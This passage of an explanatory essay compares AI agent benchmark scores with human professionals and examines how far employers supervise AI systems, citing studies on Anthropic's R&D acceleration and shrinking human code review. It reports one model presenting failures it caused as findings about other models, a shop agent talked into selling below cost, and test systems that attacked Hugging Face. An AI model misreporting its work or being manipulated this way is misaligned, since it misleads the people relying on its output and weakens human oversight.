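The other cases are just as untidy. A company that services industrial silos thinks it operates only in Alabama, but its job log shows crews working in five states, where it may also owe tax. In another, a separating couple asked how to divide their retirement accounts. Claude Opus 5.5 told them they weren't legally married and based its advice on that without verifying it. The tax rules for dividing such accounts depend on marriage, so a human adviser would normally ask whether they were married. Opus missed the need to ask, although it noticed an unasked question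 in Anna's case.

The test has 50 assignments, with a median of 30 files each. An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the listed criteria. In October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest pass rate, at 10.8%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 9.6% and Opus 5.5 at 9.2%. A pass doesn't guarantee good advice, because a system judged on twenty criteria could miss one, such as Anna's deadline, and still pass.

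Tax experts wrote the assignments and reviewed each one in three stages to check that it was solvable. These checks don't show how many tax advisers would meet 95% of the criteria at the first attempt. Surge AI and Mercor also have something to gain from low scores, because they sell training data and expert labour to AI developers. But both have published their tasks, so readers can check whether the criteria are reasonable.

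### Work that a colleague would send back

Epoch AI has tested systems on its own employees' work, where the unstated requirements include the office's habits and standards. Its researcher Anson Ho began in February 2026 by trying to automate his own job. *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the plan, which was to pick tasks that people regularly do at work and check from time to time how well AI can do them. The systems failed all of his tasks, but he expected that to change before the end of the decade.

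By October Epoch AI had eleven tasks and six models to test. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, write that the tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Each task had a rubric listing what Epoch AI would expect of an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would hand a task over to a model only if it met 100% of them. If an employee had submitted any of the models' work, her colleagues would have rejected it or asked for changes.

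The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that called for judgment. They could suggest promising research topics but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small pilot experiment on other language models. It had to choose a token budget, which limits how much text a model can produce, and its choice was so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the tested models' abilities.

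This mistake is worse than leaving out a section, because a reader unfamiliar with the setup would have learned something false about the models and might have planned the main experiment around it. An experienced researcher who saw more than a fifth of her runs come back empty would suspect her own settings first. A brief is unlikely to include that instruction, because the person writing it doesn't know what will go wrong.

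The graphic task tested whether Fable 5.1 could infer Epoch AI's house style from many examples of its charts. Fable 5.1 produced a chart that was far too cluttered, whereas an Epoch designer given the same task made a simple one. The designer may never have seen a written rule about how much to leave out, but people have told her for years when a chart was too busy. The finished charts that Fable 5.1 received don't show what her colleagues rejected.

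Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch AI removed that task from the test and now partly automates the step in its daily work. The 65% is therefore an average over tasks that AI can't yet take over. If all the tasks counted equally, adding a twelfth with a perfect score would raise the average only to about 68%. But if Epoch AI keeps removing tasks as models master them, the score could stay level for years while AI does more and more of the office's work.

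In November, Hong reported on six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of general capability, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. These two also fell short of the employee standard. A model can therefore lead on a wide range of tests and still not produce work that this office would accept from its staff.

Epoch AI doesn't sell a language model, but its employees were setting the standard for their own jobs and may have been demanding. The standard is also the one Epoch AI applies to finished work. Employees send back each other's first drafts too, so a fair comparison would need rubric scores for those drafts.

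### Hard work with a complete brief

A system can also score badly when the assignment is complete. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 1,490 assignments that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built with more than 250 professionals. The professionals submitted projects that had taken them days or weeks, and had to specify the input files, the software, the expected result and how to score it. A committee of experts checks that each assignment gives enough context before admitting it, though 323 of the 1,490 were still waiting for final review when the paper came out.

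The Berkeley test can include only tasks whose results a program can check. Reproducing an existing game qualifies, since a program can compare the two versions, but "Design an RPG game with monsters" does not. The test therefore leaves little room for deciding what the client wants. Its tasks are hard because they are long and often need specialist software, which the system has to operate by mouse as well as by code.

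PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (July 2026) reported that the best system, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, completed 26.2% of the assignments, with no partial credit given. It completed 8.6% of the hardest group, while Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code completed none. Sun and colleagues put the average for that group below 1%, but PYMNTS gives 2.6%. One set of runs used 763 million tokens, cost $630, and succeeded 2.9% of the time.

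The project was led by a university, which has less to gain commercially than Mercor or Surge AI. Sun told a reporter that the team wanted to check predictions that AI would surpass people in almost all jobs by 2027. The professionals had already finished the projects they submitted, so people can do the work, but that doesn't tell us how many would pass the automatic checks if they started from the written brief.

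OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* later announced a new high on the same exam, 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 above Claude Fable 5.2. But IBTimes UK notes that this is a partial-credit score on 122 tasks, so it can't be compared with the 26.2%. Fable's score covers only 113 tasks, because the leaderboard excluded nine in which a different model was used. The 5.5-point lead therefore compares scores on slightly different sets of tasks, and it was published by a company advertising its own product.

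### Fifty-five people take the test

*One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) offers a clearer comparison with people, this time in finance. It introduces GAUGE, a test in which systems build financial models to value companies. The researchers also had 12 senior analysts, 18 junior analysts and 25 finance students do three tasks each. People and systems received the same files, had to produce the same three documents, had no internet access and were scored in the same way. The main difference was that the people had no time limit. They typically took 3.25 to 4.5 hours per attempt.

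| Who did the tasks | Average score, counting unfinished work as zero |
|---|---|
| Senior analysts | 88.3 |
| Junior analysts | 66.0 |
| Best AI system | 53.4 |
| Finance students | 43.2 |

All 12 senior analysts beat the best system, as did about half of the juniors and students (21 of 43). These results date from July 2026, and newer models may do better.

Experience improves analysts' judgment more than their mechanical skill. Seniors scored 92.5 on the mechanical side of the work and juniors 85.8, but on judgment seniors scored 88.9 and juniors only 59.1. A junior analyst can build a working spreadsheet nearly as well as a senior one but is much worse at deciding what should go into it. The wholesaler may therefore conclude that a system is nearly ready if she compares it with a trainee, but far from ready if she compares it with the clerk, who has been there for years.

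### How 65%, 41% and 12% can all be true

In October 2026, the best systems scored 65% on Epoch AI's tasks. In November, the best scores were 41% on the Remote Labor Index and 12% on GDPx. Some of the spread comes from comparing different models, but a single model's results also vary widely.

| Test | What the score counts | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
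| Epoch AI's staff work | Requirements met | 65% | 65% | not given |
| Remote Labor Index | Projects accepted | 17.9% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| Surge AI's tax test | Attempts meeting at least 95% of the criteria | 9.6% | not given | 9.2% |
| GDPx | Tasks passed | not given | not given | 12% |

Part of the difference comes from what the scores measure. The average share of requirements met can be much higher than the pass rate, as with the partial and binary scores on OSWorld 2.0. Suppose a system hands in five pieces of work that meet 96%, 80%, 70%, 50% and 29% of their requirements. Its average is 65%, but its pass rate is 20% if passing requires meeting 95% of requirements, as in the tax test, and zero if passing requires meeting all of them.

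On the Remote Labor Index, graders compare the work with a professional's version rather than with a list of requirements. If the professional's version had much the same faults as the piece that met 80% of the requirements, graders could accept both that piece and the best one, making the rate 40%. The same five pieces of work can therefore score 65%, 40%, 20% or zero.

The assignments also differ. Epoch AI used the ordinary work of one office, except for the task it had already handed over. The Remote Labor Index consists mostly of design, video and similar projects that freelancers had sold. GDPx has long assignments in specialist fields, and Mercor deliberately made its tasks hard for language models. None of these sets is a random sample of what office workers do in a week, so scores such as 12% on GDPx and 65% at Epoch AI don't measure how much of a lawyer's job AI can do or what share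 of employees it can replace.

Under30CEO advises companies to collect five real tasks and give each AI product the same messy files they would give a new employee. Tuesday's note about the restaurant would be a good one. The manager would have to give the system all three accounts and the old emails, leave the expired discount out of her instructions, and mark the system down if it missed the discount.

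## How much do employers let them do without supervision?

A new accounts clerk may know the payment software well on her first day, but few firms would let her send £20,000 to a supplier that week without a second signature. Employers have to make the same decision about a language-model system, and its test score is only one factor. A manager might still insist on checking every page from a system that handled the note about the restaurant account well, while a much worse system might run unattended because nobody thought to check it.

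### From operator to observer

Engineers graded machines by how closely people supervise them long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea equipment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user. The table applies these five levels to a junior clerk and to the invoice system.

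| Level | The user's role | Junior clerk | Invoice system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator, who directs every action | Types a letter that the manager dictates | Drafts one reminder on request |
| 2 | Collaborator, who shares the planning and the work | Splits the overdue accounts with the manager | Drafts letters while the manager edits them and writes some herself |
| 3 | Consultant, who gives advice and preferences | Runs the collection but asks how to treat the largest customer | Does the same, and asks the same question |
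| 4 | Approver, who steps in for failures and risky cases | Works alone but needs a signature to extend credit | Sends routine reminders and waits for approval on debts over £5,000 |
| 5 | Observer, who can only watch or press an emergency stop | Hardly ever happens | Runs every Monday while the manager reads the log |

Few employees work at level 5, since even a finance director has a board that can question and overrule her. Software reaches that level more easily. A thermostat works at level 5, and so does Voyager, a Minecraft-playing system that Feng and colleagues use as an example. A high level means that the user rarely intervenes, whether or not the work is good. Feng and colleagues put Manus at level 4, and in the same year it completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

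Other scales combine permission with ability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces one in which a fully autonomous system can perform all tasks without oversight, and reports that no such system is in operation yet. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the wholesaler could have a fully autonomous system immediately by removing the approval step.

The level varies from task to task. The clerk may send ordinary reminders without asking, ask before giving a customer extra time, and have no access to the payroll. The level can also change without anyone intending it. Feng and colleagues ask how designers can prevent "meaningless approvals" at level 4. A manager who must approve 200 reminders every Monday may soon click "yes" without reading them, which brings the system close to level 5.

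### What Anthropic hands over

AI companies should be among the quickest to delegate, since they know the systems best and can use new ones before anyone else. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, so it wasn't at level 5. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The automated judge for the freelance projects agreed with people on older systems but became too lenient as the work improved, so the rise at Anthropic may also be overstated.

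Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineers who direct and review code instead of typing it. In the second quarter of 2026 they merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculates that a researcher's effective output must still have more than doubled if each line is as good and as concise as before, but others at METR disagree.

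METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* presents METR's main conclusions at length. METR estimates that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The public version of METR's report centres on an index of combined benchmark scores, which since October 2025 had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

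Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the benchmark figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Outsiders can't examine the best evidence, because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

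Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people and less through fully autonomous work, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. If METR is right about the speedup, a company can benefit greatly from these systems while people keep directing them.

The benefit to each researcher may be much larger than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve through better algorithms and through more training compute. Suppose each normally contributes half of the progress, and compute keeps growing as before. To double the total, algorithms then have to improve three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments, and in a simple model where the two matter equally,

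rate of discovery = √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same computing power, tripling the rate therefore takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range for this step is four to nine times. She raises her estimate to about ten times because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Anthropic staff gave a similar figure in informal Slack polls. Those using the best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers. The match with Cotra's estimate isn't strong support either, because squaring magnifies any error in the starting number. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same calculation gives a little over three.

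Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves a clear majority of a set of research tasks representing about a month of unpublished academic work, but Mowshowitz quotes METR's view that the model is unlikely to be able to fully automate Anthropic's research.

### Faster by feel

People have badly misjudged how much AI helps them. In a randomized trial in early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools were making them faster.

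That result is now old. METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but considers the data unreliable (METR, 2026), mainly because more and more developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI. Those who refuse are probably among the people AI helps most, so their absence makes the tools look less useful than they are.

METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. By their median estimates, they worked three times as fast and their work was worth 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on how the survey worded the question about value. The respondents evidently thought that much of the extra speed went into things of little value. METR gives reasons to doubt even the value estimates.

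### The reviewers' queue

In most software firms, a programmer submits a change as a "pull request", and a colleague reads it before it joins the shared code. Software is a good place to observe supervision because the records show who approved each change.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company with a "2x mandate" for AI-assisted work. AI came to write about 90% of the changes. The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

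These percentages understate the growth in unreviewed work, because the total number of changes also rose. Of every 100 changes in early 2025, about 11 went through without a human review. By the end of the period, there were 310 changes for every original 100, and about 99 of them went through without a human review, nine times as many. He and colleagues conclude that reviewers did not get faster and that the company kept pace by letting more changes skip human review.

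AI-written changes were also harder to review. They were larger, with a median of 66 lines compared with 41 for other changes. After the mandate, they received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval, even after adjusting for size. They were accepted as often as other changes, but that is weak evidence of equal quality because so many had no human reader.

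The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports the same bottleneck inside Anthropic, which explains it by Amdahl's law. If a share f of a job becomes k times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f / k)

Suppose a programmer spends 60% of their time writing code and the rest reviewing it. If writing becomes ten times faster, the whole job becomes about 2.2 times faster, and even instant writing would make it only 2.5 times faster. If reviewing also takes a fifth longer because the code is unfamiliar, ten-times-faster writing makes the job only about 1.9 times faster. The company can exceed this limit only by reviewing less or reviewing faster.

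AI-written code still seems to need human review. METR reported in a March 2026 entry in its *Notes* that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests in a well-known benchmark. The systems tested were recent at the time, and newer ones are probably better.

Open-source projects vary more. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes that did. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it. For contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%, but it was already lower than other contributors' in early 2024,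 at about 50%, before such AI tools were in use.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when people made changes together with AI, contributors with little responsibility for a project got them approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than its core members did. Normally, newcomers' work gets the closest reading. Most of these joint changes had no explicit review, though some may have been trivial. The low level of supervision is not evidence that maintainers had tested the systems and come to trust them.

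### What the clerk is trusted with

Firms supervise employees partly by reviewing their work and partly by holding them responsible for mistakes. If the clerk threatens to sue a customer who has already paid, she has to call him, apologize and explain the mistake to her manager. The system can write the apology, but the usual penalties described in principal-agent theory don't work on it, so the manager who approved the letter has to answer for it. This gives her more reason to read the system's letters carefully than the clerk's, but she has less time for each because there are 200 every Monday.

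The clerk also earns her independence. After a year without a serious mistake, her manager stops checking the routine letters and gives her a higher spending limit. A system can build up a record too, and faster, since it sends more letters. But the provider may replace the model overnight, and a year of good letters from the old model is only indirect evidence about the new one. The wholesaler would have to go back to checking the system's work after each replacement, at least where mistakes are expensive.

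Employers need more than competence from anyone who handles money or confidential information. The clerk can see customers' bank details and perhaps her colleagues' salaries, and she knows what she may tell to whom. She also knows that a friendly customer may be after a discount. Customers persuaded Claudius, Anthropic's shopkeeping system, to sell tungsten below cost, so some would probably try to persuade an invoice system to write off their debts if it had the power to do so.

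The wholesaler can enforce limits on software that she can't build into a clerk. She can have a programmer make the payment tool reject anything over £500 and keep the salary files out of the system's reach. Within those limits, she might let it work with no supervision at all. This takes much less trust than giving a person the same freedom, but the limits also prevent the sensible exceptions an experienced clerk would make.

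It is harder to set limits on dealings with colleagues. If the sales manager has promised a customer a credit note and forgotten to record it, the clerk knows him well enough to ask, and he will usually tell her. A system can send him the same question, but he may not answer as promptly or admit the mistake to a program that logs everything. His response depends on the office as much as on the model.

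### Too weak, too risky or too new

Employers may limit what they delegate to a language model because it lacks ability, because its mistakes could be expensive, or out of habit. If the model lacks ability, we would expect employers to correct much of the work they check. If they are worried about liability, we would expect them to closely supervise work where mistakes could be expensive, even when the model rarely makes them. If the reason is habit, we would expect similar firms with similar systems to delegate different amounts.

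Anthropic's research offers the clearest evidence that AI's limited ability is why employers still supervise it. The company has a strong incentive to use its own product and little attachment to working without it, and a failed experiment usually wastes only time and computing power. Yet people still direct most of the work. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Security concerns may also explain some of the supervision, especially after systems under test attacked Hugging Face in July.

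In ordinary offices, the cost of a mistake probably matters more. Anthropic estimated from usage in November 2025 that Claude was proficient in large parts of some occupations, such as data entry, though its success rate fell as tasks got longer. Here too Claude did the rating, by answering questions about anonymized conversations. But even an accurate success rate wouldn't tell an employer what to leave unsupervised. Checking a piece of work is worth the money if

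p × d × c > r

where p is the chance of an error, d is the chance that the reviewer catches it, c is what the error would cost and r is the cost of the review. Suppose the invoice system makes a mistake once in 200 items, the manager catches four in five, and checking an item takes her two minutes, or about 67p of her time. For a reminder, where a mistake might cost £50 in goodwill, the check saves 20p on average and isn't worth doing. For a £10,000 payment that might go to a fraudster, it saves £40. The system is equally reliable in both cases, but it belongs at level 5 for reminders and at level 4 for payments.

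Habit is the hardest explanation to test, and it can lead to more supervision or less. Some managers will keep reading every letter long after they have stopped finding errors. The developers who wouldn't join METR's second experiment had formed the opposite habit. At the company He and colleagues studied, supervision fell because there was too much to read, rather than because of any judgment about ability or risk.

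The wholesaler can find out which explanation applies to her by having the manager approve every letter for a month and record each change. A few deliberate errors mixed in would show whether the manager is still reading. If she catches them and corrects one real letter in ten, the system isn't ready. If she catches them and corrects almost none of the real letters, she can stop checking the reminders but keep checking the payments. If she misses the planted errors, the system has already been working without effective supervision.
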